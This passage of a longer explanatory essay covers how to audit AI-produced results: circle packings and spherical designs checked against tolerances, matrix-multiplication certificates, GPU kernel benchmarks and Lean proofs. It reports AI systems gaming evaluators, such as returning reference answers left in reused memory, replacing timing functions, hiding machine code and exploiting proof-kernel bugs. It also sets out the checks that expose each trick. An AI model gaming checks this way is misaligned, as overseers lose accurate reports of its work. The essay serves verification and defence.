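| ThetaEvolve | 10⁻⁶ | 2.63598308 |

Even without the coordinates, a reader can work out how much the tolerance could have contributed. With a tolerance of ε, two circles may overlap by up to ε, and a circle may stick out of the square by up to ε. Reducing every radius by ε while keeping the centers in place removes all of these violations and lowers the sum by 26ε, which is 0.000026 for ε = 10⁻⁶. ShinkaEvolve's packing led AlphaEvolve's by 0.00012, so at least 0.000094 of that lead does not come from the tolerance. Lange and colleagues needed to reduce each radius by only 10⁻⁸, which lowered the sum by 0.00000026.

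The difference between ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve is far too small for this argument. Wang and colleagues list ThetaEvolve's 2.63598308 as an improvement on ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598283, a lead of 0.00000025. But the ShinkaEvolve figure is the sum after the radii were reduced. Before that it was 2.635983099, slightly higher than ThetaEvolve's. In the worst case, repairing ThetaEvolve's packing would reduce its sum by about a hundred times its lead. We can't tell from these sums which packing is better, but an exact checker could determine that in seconds with both sets of coordinates. Wang and colleagues do treat the version with a tolerance as a separate problem, and their claim to have beaten AlphaEvolve would still hold after the worst-case repair.

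Beating AlphaEvolve's packing doesn't prove that the newer systems search better. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the AlphaEvolve team published a simplified packing with truncated values because the existing record tables gave only three decimal places. Other groups refined that packing, and AlphaEvolve then beat their refinements in a brief new experiment. Truncation may not explain the whole gap, since Wang and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's packing is symmetric and theirs is not.

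A tolerance can be useful during the search. When Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with AlphaEvolve's strict checker, it needed more samples than the tolerant run and ended at 2.635977709, 0.000005 below that run's repaired packing. They recommend searching under a relaxed rule and repairing the result afterward. Two runs are weak evidence that this gives better packings, but the approach is safe as long as the final check has no tolerance.

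### When the condition is an equation

Reducing the radii works because a packing only has to satisfy inequalities, which leave room for adjustment. An approximate solution to an equation can't be repaired this way, and there may be no exact solution nearby.

Spherical designs are a good example. A spherical t-design is a finite set of points on a sphere such that, for every polynomial of degree t or less, the average over the points equals the average over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve produced sets of 198, 200, 202 and 204 points for t = 19, and of 234 and 236 points for t = 21, all of which would improve on the known results. The evaluator accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸. This threshold is looser than it looks because the error is a sum of squares, and a squared discrepancy of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a discrepancy of 10⁻⁴. Georgiev and colleagues describe these sets as high-precision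 candidates and leave certification to future work.

To certify the result, an auditor would have to prove that an exact solution exists near the approximate one. This is easy with a single equation. No finite decimal solves x² = 2, but 1.4142² is less than 2 and 1.4143² is more than 2, so a solution must lie between 1.4142 and 1.4143. For a system of equations, the auditor can construct a continuous function that leaves a point unchanged exactly when that point is a solution, then use interval arithmetic to show that the function maps a small box around the approximate solution into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the box contains a point that the function leaves unchanged, which is an exact solution. Georgiev and colleagues suggest a fixed-point method of this kind, using the software library FLINT for the interval arithmetic.

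Other mathematicians had already proved in a similar way that seven cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Their calculation took about four months of computer time for one arrangement and one month for another. AlphaEvolve found an approximate arrangement in two hours. Its score, the sum of the squared errors in the distances, was around 10⁻²³, so each distance was off by roughly 3 × 10⁻¹² at most. That is accurate enough to attempt a rigorous proof by similar techniques. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never got the score below 0.003. This suggests that eight cylinders can't all touch one another, but a failed search doesn't prove it.

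Researchers can sometimes avoid approximate equations. One problem asks how often a given number of points can lie on a given number of lines. Rounded numbers can't establish whether a point lies exactly on a line, so the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. The evaluator could then check every case exactly. However, this restriction excludes some arrangements of points and lines that can't be drawn on a whole-number grid.

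### A certificate with seven million parameters

An algorithm with matrix-multiplication exponent ω needs roughly n^ω operations to multiply two large n × n matrices. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on this value from 2.371339 to 2.371177. A new optimization method achieved about 60% of this improvement. The rest came from letting AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimization program. Each version of the program took about five hours to run on one graphics processor.

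The output of the search is a list of nearly seven million parameters, most of which are probabilities. Fixed formulas turn the parameters into two quantities, E and M. By a theorem of Josh Alman and colleagues, if the parameters satisfy

E + M × Ω ≥ 8 × log₂ 7

for some number Ω, then ω is at most Ω. It makes no difference how anyone found the parameters. The program that produced them may contain bugs or exploit rounding errors, and the bound is still correct if the inequality holds.

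The check itself can also introduce rounding errors. For given values of E and M, the lowest Ω that satisfies the inequality is (8 × log₂ 7 − E) / M. If rounding makes E or M slightly too large, the bound comes out too low, and a search for low values will tend to find parameters for which this happens. Dupont and colleagues therefore ran a separate verification after the search. They rounded the parameters to fractions, did all the sums and products in rational arithmetic, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction that makes the inequality slightly harder to satisfy. For example, log₂ 7 is 2.80735492…, and a larger value makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so 2.80735493 is safe. Quantities added to E need rounding down, and quantities subtracted from it need rounding up.

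One part of E, a penalty, has no direct formula. It depends on the maximum entropy (a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is) among all distributions with the same marginals, meaning the same totals along each of three coordinates. A program has to search for this maximum. If it stopped too early, the maximum it found would be too small, making the penalty too small and the bound on ω too low.

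Dupont and colleagues solved this with a small certificate for each maximum. It contains a distribution y with the required marginals and numbers λ, one for each value of each coordinate, plus a constant. At every point, the logarithm of y must be within ε of the sum of the matching λ's and the constant. The maximum entropy then lies between H(y), the entropy of y, and H(y) + 2ε.

The proof uses the fact that entropy is concave, so its graph never rises above its tangent plane at y. Moving from y to another distribution with the same marginals doesn't change the total contribution of the λ's, so only the errors matter. Each error is at most ε, and the absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2, which gives the limit of 2ε. The verification can use this upper limit in place of the true maximum. If the program approximated the maximum poorly, ε is large and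 the bound on ω is weaker than it could have been, but still true.

A reader still has to trust the theorem of Alman and colleagues and the code that evaluates the formulas. Dupont and colleagues were preparing a repository for the verification code and the solution when they wrote the paper, so its first readers could check the reasoning but not run the calculation.

### What a certificate leaves open

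A certificate for a construction proves that something at least this good exists, but not that the construction is optimal. As Tao points out, AlphaEvolve can give only one-sided bounds, except in a few problems where a matching "dual" optimization problem supplies the bound from the other side.

A valid construction may not be optimal. Georgiev and colleagues could measure how far short some constructions fell on one problem, which asks for a way to write N! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N) as a product of N factors whose smallest factor is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve beat the existing benchmark for 20 values of N, but exact calculations later showed that it had reached the optimum for only 10 of them. For N = 450, its smallest factor was 134, whereas the optimum is 137. All 20 factorizations were valid, and nobody could tell from the factorizations alone which were optimal.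 Similarly, AlphaEvolve's bound of 1.1584 for sums and differences is still true, but two later papers raised it to 1.173050 and 1.173077.

Checking particular cases doesn't prove a general formula. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the evaluator tested programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for those sizes, but one of its programs gave inconsistent results for other sizes.

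Larger tests can mislead too. In another problem, the goal was to find a set of N numbers modulo a prime with few distinct sums and few distinct products. In the best known constructions, the larger of these two counts is about N^1.5. With primes of around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The team analyzed the method and concluded that the advantage came from the size of the sets and would become negligible as they grew. The counts were correct, but they were not evidence of a lower exponent.

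A certificate also does not establish that a result is new. The team once thought that AlphaEvolve had noticeably improved on the best known Kakeya sets in four dimensions. When they later searched the literature, they found essentially the same construction in a paper by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao. The construction was valid and still led to a more precise calculation of the size of such sets, but the larger improvement was not new. For many problems, checking for earlier results also means asking the people who keep the record tables.

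## Checking algorithms and claimed speedups

A new algorithm usually comes with claims that it is correct and that it needs less computation than the alternatives. Readers can sometimes check both claims exactly, as they can check a packing of circles. More often, the algorithm is a program that someone has tested on a limited number of inputs and timed on one machine, and a search can exploit both the tests and the timing.

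### A method that anyone can check

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, A and B, has 48 steps. Each step adds up entries of A, weighted by fixed coefficients, does the same with entries of B, and multiplies the two sums. Each entry of the product C is then a weighted sum of the 48 results, again with fixed coefficients. Multiplications by fixed coefficients aren't counted in the 48. The method can therefore be written as a table with 48 rows, each holding coefficients u for the entries of A, v for those of B, and w for those of C.

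A short program can check the table without rounding, because the coefficients are built from integers and half-integers. For each choice of one entry from A, one from B and one from C, it multiplies the matching coefficients u × v × w in every row and adds up the 48 results. The sum must be 1 if the chosen entry of C should contain the product of the chosen entries of A and B, and 0 otherwise. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 choices, and 64 of them must give 1. If all 4,096 sums are right, the method works for every pair of matrices.

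The dispute that followed the announcement was about what to compare the method with. Google DeepMind compared it with Strassen's, which needs 49 multiplications. Critics pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 in 1968, and Abraham Waksman one with 46 in 1970. Both of these older methods need entries that commute, meaning that xy = yx. To compute a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, for example, Winograd used the product

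(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁.

Subtracting a₁a₂ and b₂b₁ leaves a₁b₁ + b₂a₂, which is the right answer if b₂a₂ = a₂b₂. The method saves multiplications because a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A and b₂b₁ only on a column of B, so it can compute each once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices it needs 48 products: 32 for the 16 entries of C, 8 for the rows of A and 8 for the columns of B.

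To multiply large matrices, a program divides each one into 16 blocks, treats the blocks as the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix, and repeats this inside every block. Winograd's and Waksman's methods fail here because they need entries that commute, and matrices generally don't. AlphaEvolve's method works because it always keeps the factor from A on the left. Repeated in this way, its 48 multiplications lead to roughly n^2.792 operations for n × n matrices, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's 49. Google DeepMind's comparison with Strassen is right for this use, but a method with fewer multiplications has existed since 1970 for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers.

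Passing even one random test is strong evidence that a table like this is correct. If the table is wrong, the error in some entry of C is a polynomial of degree two in the entries of A and B. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, that error has at most a 2 in a million chance of being zero if the tester draws every entry of A and B at random from a million whole numbers. The same test is much weaker evidence for a GPU kernel, because a program can treat the test inputs differently from other inputs, while a table of coefficients can't.

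### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics processors. It translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, into CUDA and improved the kernels with an evolutionary search. The company claimed that common PyTorch operations ran 10 to 100 times faster, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

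Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford. The median speedup was 1.34 times, but the largest claimed speedups were 381 times on instance normalization, which rescales data inside a network, and 147 times on multiplying lower triangular matrices. The team published about 30,000 of the system's GPU kernels, so outsiders could run them.

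Outside users could not reproduce the large speedups. One GPU kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was actually about three times slower than PyTorch. Clark reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user discovered the problem by examining some of the published code.

The cause was reused memory. PyTorch keeps released GPU memory in a pool without erasing it. The evaluator ran PyTorch's own version of the operation first, which left the right answer in this memory. The candidate then requested a block of the same size for its output, received the one containing the answer, and returned it without doing the full computation. The output was correct, so the evaluator accepted it. Users exposed the exploit by running the candidate first, which made it fail because the memory held no answer for it to return.

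The exploit was already known. On February 14, six days before the date on Sakana's paper, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described removing a result that was "way too fast", probably because of the same kind of memory reuse. Halfacree reports that Sakana had also thrown out some early results that reused the output of a PyTorch run. Removing the cases someone had noticed left the flaw in the evaluator, which kept accepting others.

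By February 24, Sakana had admitted that the system had found a memory exploit "in a number of cases" and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologized and promised a revision. The amended paper credits the Twitter user main_horse and puts the memory exploit at "a small percentage of cases". It gives the same median speedup as before, which is plausible because a few false extreme values barely change a median. A results page by Lange, Prasad and colleagues still listed the speedups of 381 and 147 times in November 2025.

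### Right answers to trivial tasks

The amended paper still highlighted speedups of at least 50 times for diagonal matrix multiplication and fused 3D convolutions. Sakana's next paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), explains how such results can arise without any memory exploit and gives an example for each operation.

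Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales the rows of the other matrix. The PyTorch code in the KernelBench task built the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and ran a general multiplication. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, that takes about 69 billion multiplications instead of 17 million. The generated GPU kernel rescaled the rows and was 51 times faster, but a small change to the PyTorch code would have produced much the same speedup.

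The convolution task applied a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, to lists containing a single number. The result is always 1, so the final output doesn't depend on the input. The GPU kernel wrote out this constant and was 124 times faster. Its source code still includes the whole convolution, but nothing uses the result, so the compiler can remove it. The program would pass any correctness test because its output is right for every input. An auditor would have to notice that the task is trivial, for example by checking whether the reference output changes when the input does.

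Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. They then excluded nearly 90 tasks because the output was close to zero or barely varied, or because the PyTorch code was inefficient, and the average fell to 1.49. Most of these tasks were excluded because a language model judged their PyTorch code inefficient, so 1.49 is a rough figure.

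The paper introduced a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each GPU kernel with several input shapes and starting values. It can also cover the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a network. The best speedups on the benchmark's forward-pass tasks were about 2.5x. Sakana AI has since replaced its original announcement with the paper's abstract.

### Tests for the common exploits

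Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the original benchmark, lists four common exploits. Each has a fairly simple test.

| Exploit | Why the evaluator accepts it | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The program calls an existing library function and contains no GPU kernel of its own | The library's answer is right | Use a profiler to list what runs on the GPU |
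| The program contains a new GPU kernel but never calls it | The answer comes from other code | Break the GPU kernel on purpose and see whether the output changes |
| The GPU kernel does nothing and returns memory that holds the reference answer | The answer in memory is right | Fill the memory with invalid values, run the candidate before the reference, and change the inputs every time |
| The timer misses some of the work | The output is right by the time the evaluator reads it | Wait for all GPU work to finish before stopping the timer |

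Reversing the order is not enough if the evaluator repeats a test with the same inputs, because the memory may still hold the answer from the previous round. New random inputs make the old answer wrong, and overwriting the memory removes it.

A program can also get past the second test in the table. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a program that ran PyTorch's standard code and then used a new GPU kernel only to copy the result. Breaking the copying step would change the output, so the kernel would seem to matter, but a profiler would show that PyTorch did nearly all the work. The paper used two checks against such cases: a static analysis of which code the program can reach, and a language model as a judge.

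Random test inputs help only if they include cases where a shortcut fails. The operation ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU program by GPT-5.5 that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test input and, if so, returned it unchanged. The standard test drew random numbers between 0 and 1, so the output was always correct, and the evaluator reported a 374-fold speedup. One negative number in the test input would have exposed the shortcut, but drawing more inputs from the same range would never have produced one.

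A speedup measured on one input shape may not hold on others. When Lange, Sun and colleagues tried their GPU kernels on new shapes, some kernels for simple operations lost part of their speedup, while one for a block of an image-recognition network kept it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the shapes fixed because programmers legitimately write GPU kernels for one particular shape. Both choices are reasonable, provided that anyone reporting a speedup measured on one shape also states the shape.

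### How to time a GPU kernel

The main processor puts work in a queue for the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a simple timer on the main processor may measure only the time taken to submit the work. The evaluator has to wait for the GPU to finish, which is called synchronization, before it stops the timer.

A GPU can also have several queues, called streams. If the timer measures only one stream and the program puts its work on another, the measured time may be close to zero. METR removed 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them properly. This strict rule may also have removed some valid solutions.

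An earlier run can affect the next one without any exploit. Natalie Serrino warned in a talk at a 2025 AI Engineer conference that a candidate may benefit from cached data if it runs right after the original. A program's first run is also often slower than its later runs, so testers discard a few warm-up runs.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's procedure for timing GPU programs. The evaluator fixes the GPU's clock speed, does 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and repeats this three times. Before every timed run, it clears the GPU's cache by writing zeros to 256 MB of memory, and it copies the inputs to a new address. It changes the address because some programs had saved the answer from an earlier run and returned it whenever the input had the same address.

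Some timing exploits look like ordinary bugs. In one program that Lin and colleagues examined, the first pass computed and filled in the right answer. It was also supposed to record the GPU's work for later replay, but a mix-up between streams left the recording empty. The program passed the correctness check, and then every timed replay finished very quickly because it did no work.

Very short tasks are hard to time accurately, even when the program doesn't exploit the evaluator. In the first version of KernelBench, dozens of tasks took microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a GPU kernel could make up most of the measured time. Suppose that launching takes 5 microseconds and the computation takes 8. Halving the computation time reduces the total from 13 to 9, which looks like a speedup of 1.4 times instead of 2. The updated benchmark uses larger inputs so that most tasks take 1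 to 15 milliseconds. Its ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

### What the hardware rules out

A reader can reject some claims without the code, using only the size of the task and the specifications of the GPU. Adding two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 32-bit numbers means reading two matrices and writing a third. Each has about 16.8 million entries of four bytes, so the GPU has to move about 201 MB. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU in Sakana's experiments, moves at most 3.35 TB per second to and from its main memory. The addition therefore takes at least

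201 MB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 60 microseconds.

A time of 5 microseconds would require 40 TB per second, 12 times as much as the memory can deliver.

This limit assumes that all the data travels to or from main memory, but the H100 has a 50 MB cache that may hold some of the data from an earlier run. Even if the cache held 50 MB of the data, moving the remaining 151 MB would take 45 microseconds, so 5 microseconds is still impossible. With 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, all the data would fit in the cache and a legitimate program could in principle beat the main-memory limit on repeated runs, which is another reason to clear the cache.

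For other operations, arithmetic sets the limit. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. This takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic needs roughly 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only 0.03 milliseconds, and the limit is the longer of the two times.

The same reasoning limits the possible speedup. If PyTorch takes 80 microseconds for the addition above, no GPU kernel that reads its data from main memory can be more than a third faster. ReLU also does little except move data, so a genuine 374-fold speedup would mean that PyTorch had been using less than 0.3% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. That would be very surprising for such a simple operation in a mature library.

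Many exploits produce believable speedups of two or three times, so a false time can still be above the limit. If the task is trivial, as with the softmax that always returns 1, a time below the limit can be correct. Lin and colleagues compute limits automatically for the 235 tasks in their benchmark. Their calculation uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so it can miss a legitimate shortcut. When a GPU kernel beats the limit, they inspect both the program and the limit.

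### Where practice stands in 2026

Exploits are still common enough to change results. Lin and colleagues report that their evaluator flagged 14.5% of the submissions from an AI optimizer for reward hacking. Some programs replaced the timing function with their own, and others returned an object that did no computation until the evaluator compared it with the right answer. A few contained machine code disguised as text, which made it unreadable in the source. The evaluator now checks that the timing functions are unchanged, accepts only ordinary PyTorch arrays as output, and has a language model inspect every submission before it runs.

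A fair baseline can matter more than catching exploits. Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, tested seven models in May 2026, taking the fastest correct program from five attempts at each task. Under the standard procedure, GPT-5.5's programs were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. With a faster PyTorch setting and additional tests on unseen inputs, they were on average only 0.88 times as fast. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster setting alone reduced the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the additional tests reduced it to 0.85.

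The setting, called TF32, slightly reduces the precision of matrix multiplication so that the GPU can use its fastest circuits, and a user can turn it on with one line of code. A GPU kernel that uses these circuits will easily beat a baseline that doesn't. The slower baseline is still the right one for a user who needs full 32-bit precision, as long as the new program also keeps full precision. The average also doesn't show that GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of the single-operation tasks, even against the faster baseline. The models had no chance to revise their programs, so a longer search might do better.

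*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, includes protection against exploits in its specification instead of leaving it to a review of the leaderboard. It describes its defenses in general terms and doesn't reveal what triggers them. This makes the defenses harder to evade, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator for mistakes.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each GPU kernel inside the software that companies use to run language models. It measures how long the model takes to start and continue its answer, and whether its accuracy suffers. The timer runs in a separate process that the kernel can't access. These measurements are close to what users care about, but they can miss a real improvement to an operation that takes up little of the total time, as can the whole-network training times in the Weco AI study. An auditor who wants to know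 whether the kernel itself is faster has to time it separately.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that new exploits, often harder to detect, kept appearing after it patched the old ones. It recommends carefully inspecting any program with a high score. Lin and colleagues require human review before a GPU kernel can become a baseline for scoring later submissions.

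## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof assistant has an easier task than an evaluator for GPU kernels, which has to anticipate every way a program might fake an answer or a running time. Each step of a formal proof, however long, must follow one of a fixed set of logical rules, and a small program called the proof kernel can check every step. If the proof kernel is correct and has checked the whole proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. Many of the known ways to get a false proof past Lean therefore work by preventing the proof kernel from checking part of the proof.

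### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof as an expression, called a term, that has this type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", we need a function that turns the first kind of pair into the second:

`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The proof kernel works out that h.2, the second part of the pair h, proves B, and that h.1 proves A. The new pair therefore proves "B and A", so the term has the right type.

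People and AI systems rarely write proof terms directly. They write source code with commands called tactics, which can, for example, simplify an equation or search the library for a useful lemma. Lean's elaborator runs the tactics and produces the term. The elaborator is large and has bugs, but Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls it "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The proof kernel checks the finished term regardless of how it was found.

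### What a reader still has to trust

The proof kernel is a program and can have bugs. The logic behind it could also in principle be inconsistent, though this is a smaller worry. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore lead to a contradiction in the strengthened set theory.

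Lean proofs normally use at most three axioms. The axiom propext makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Classical.choice picks an element from any nonempty collection. Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely. However, an author can declare more axioms, and a single false one makes every statement provable.

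The reader also has to trust the computer that runs the check, because Lean source code can run programs while Lean compiles it. A malicious proof could change other files on the machine, including the one that contains the statement. Finally, the reader has to trust the definitions behind the statement, because Lean doesn't check whether they express the informal claim.

| Route to false acceptance | Check that closes it |
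|---|---|
| The placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof | List the axioms that the theorem depends on, where "sorry" appears as an extra one |
| The author adds an axiom | Compare the same list with the three standard axioms |
| Compiled code does a calculation in place of the proof kernel | Look for the extra axiom that this normally adds to the list |
| The code changes a definition that the statement uses, such as addition | Compare the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy |
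| The code inserts an unchecked theorem or switches off the proof kernel | Run the compiled proof through the proof kernel again |
| The proof kernel has a bug | Run other proof kernels with different authors |
| The code tampers with the computer | Compile in a sandbox and check an exported copy elsewhere |

Most of these routes have been used in real cases. Niels Voss compiled a history of these cases in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum. In 2023, for example, Jannis Limperg used Lean's own programming features to create a proof of a contradiction that the list of axioms didn't reveal. Some uses of a risky route are harmless. The company Harmonic published proofs of problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that relied on compiled code, which people had repeatedly used to prove contradictions. Kim Morrison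 reviewed Harmonic's uses by hand and concluded that they were fine.

Even Lean's display can mislead. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 putting blue checkmarks beside a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem. The fault was in how Lean extracts pieces of text, not in the proof kernel.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 bug

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models that write Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, a model received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the larger model solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition. The smaller model solved 13 others, for a total of 62. The paper discussed these 13 under the heading of skill discovery, because the smaller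 model often used a technique with cardinal numbers that was absent from the larger model's proofs.

The technique triggered a bug in Lean. The tactic "apply?" searches the library for a lemma that would finish the proof, and fills the gap with "sorry" if it finds none. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) explains that Lean 4.9.0 mishandled proofs that combined this tactic with a jump between levels of types, which here came from using cardinal numbers. Lean gave no warning about the "sorry" and neither recorded the theorem nor sent it to the proof kernel. DeepSeek's checking script therefore found no error and counted the problem as solved.

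Rute knew of at least three affected proofs, one from the MiniF2F benchmark and two of the smaller model's Putnam solutions. He suspected there were more, because the smaller model used the technique so often. A later paper, *Goedel-Prover-V2*, credits the larger model with 47 Putnam problems instead of 49. Rute's two Putnam examples cannot explain this difference, because they came from the smaller model and count against the total of 62 instead.

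*DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), the forum thread where Lean users discovered the problem, shows how easily an audit can repeat the original mistake. Wang Jingting read the two Putnam proofs printed in the paper and noticed that they proved almost nothing apart from the "apply?" step. Another user then rechecked all the published MiniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and at first reported no problems, because his software relied on the same missing warning. A third user found an incomplete proof among them.

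According to Rute, compiling the proofs would not have exposed the bug. Running the compiled files through the proof kernel again would also have missed it, because the false theorems were not in those files. Checking each theorem's axioms in Lean would have exposed it, but only because Lean would have returned an error saying the theorem didn't exist.

### A false proof that passed two proof kernels

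On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The proof was false, but it contained no "sorry", and both Lean's proof kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

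De Moura traced the result to two unrelated bugs. Lean's proof kernel failed to check one part of a complicated type definition. The old version of nanoda checked that part but had a different bug, and the proof was built to exploit both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

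In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues that the case undermines independent checking. He knew of no instance where a second checker had caught an error the first had missed, and compares the second checker to a spare car that is towed everywhere and breaks down too. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this objection. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to find further mistakes in Lean's proof kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. People had gone looking for these bugs, and nobody had announced a false theorem based on them, but they show that a second proof kernel can block an exploit. A second kernel helps most if it shares no code or design with the first. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because that part was ported from Lean's code.

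Lean's developers have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner. Lean's official proof kernel checked the proof, so con-leche is not fully independent of that kernel, and a compiler bug could still affect con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, as con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

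Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. That is reassuring about agents' intentions, but the DeepSeek models did not need to intend an exploit, because training rewarded whatever the checking script accepted.

### Comparator

The organization that develops Lean, the Lean FRO, built a tool called Comparator that combines most of these checks. The auditor writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of a proof. Whoever claims the result supplies a separate solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. A short configuration file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms, normally propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes the following steps:

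1. Comparator compiles the challenge file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can change on the computer, and exports the result as data.
2. It does the same with the solution file.
3. It confirms that the theorem's statement, and every definition behind it, is the same in both exports.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported solution through Lean's proof kernel and, if the auditor chooses, through nanoda.

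The DeepSeek proofs would presumably fail at the third step. Lean never recorded the theorem, so the export would contain nothing to match against the challenge.

The result can be trusted only if the auditor's sandbox works and at least one of the proof kernels is correct. It also depends on nobody having compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, since the solution's code could have altered the challenge file.

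Comparator guarantees less when the challenge lets the solver supply a definition. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a conjecture is true. The challenge might ask for a statement S and a proof that S is equivalent to the conjecture, with the expectation that S will be "true" or "false". But a solver can define S as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this answer, so the documentation requires another check, possibly by a person, for every challenge of this kind.

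### What the Lean community wanted from a proof of an open problem

When Jason Rute started the forum discussion about standards in December 2025, he called Comparator "at best, in beta" and did not know whether anyone used it. Amateurs, professional mathematicians and AI systems were beginning to produce Lean code as evidence for new theorems. But the community had no clear notion of correctness when a proof might exploit Lean, and no guidance on verifying an important or disputed result. Rute asked for better documentation, thorough testing of Comparator, and challenge files for open problems that depend only on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

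Timothy Chow suggested concentrating on famous conjectures. He argued that the average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version of an ordinary lemma in a preprint matches the written one. He also wanted auditors to say whom they are defending against, because an AI model that stumbles on subtle bugs calls for different precautions than a government with almost unlimited resources. Kevin Buzzard doubted that documentation would help with cranks, who would not read it. Boris Alexeev thought the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat is a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one.

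Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof: does the Lean statement mean the same as the written theorem, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

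### The Riemann hypothesis

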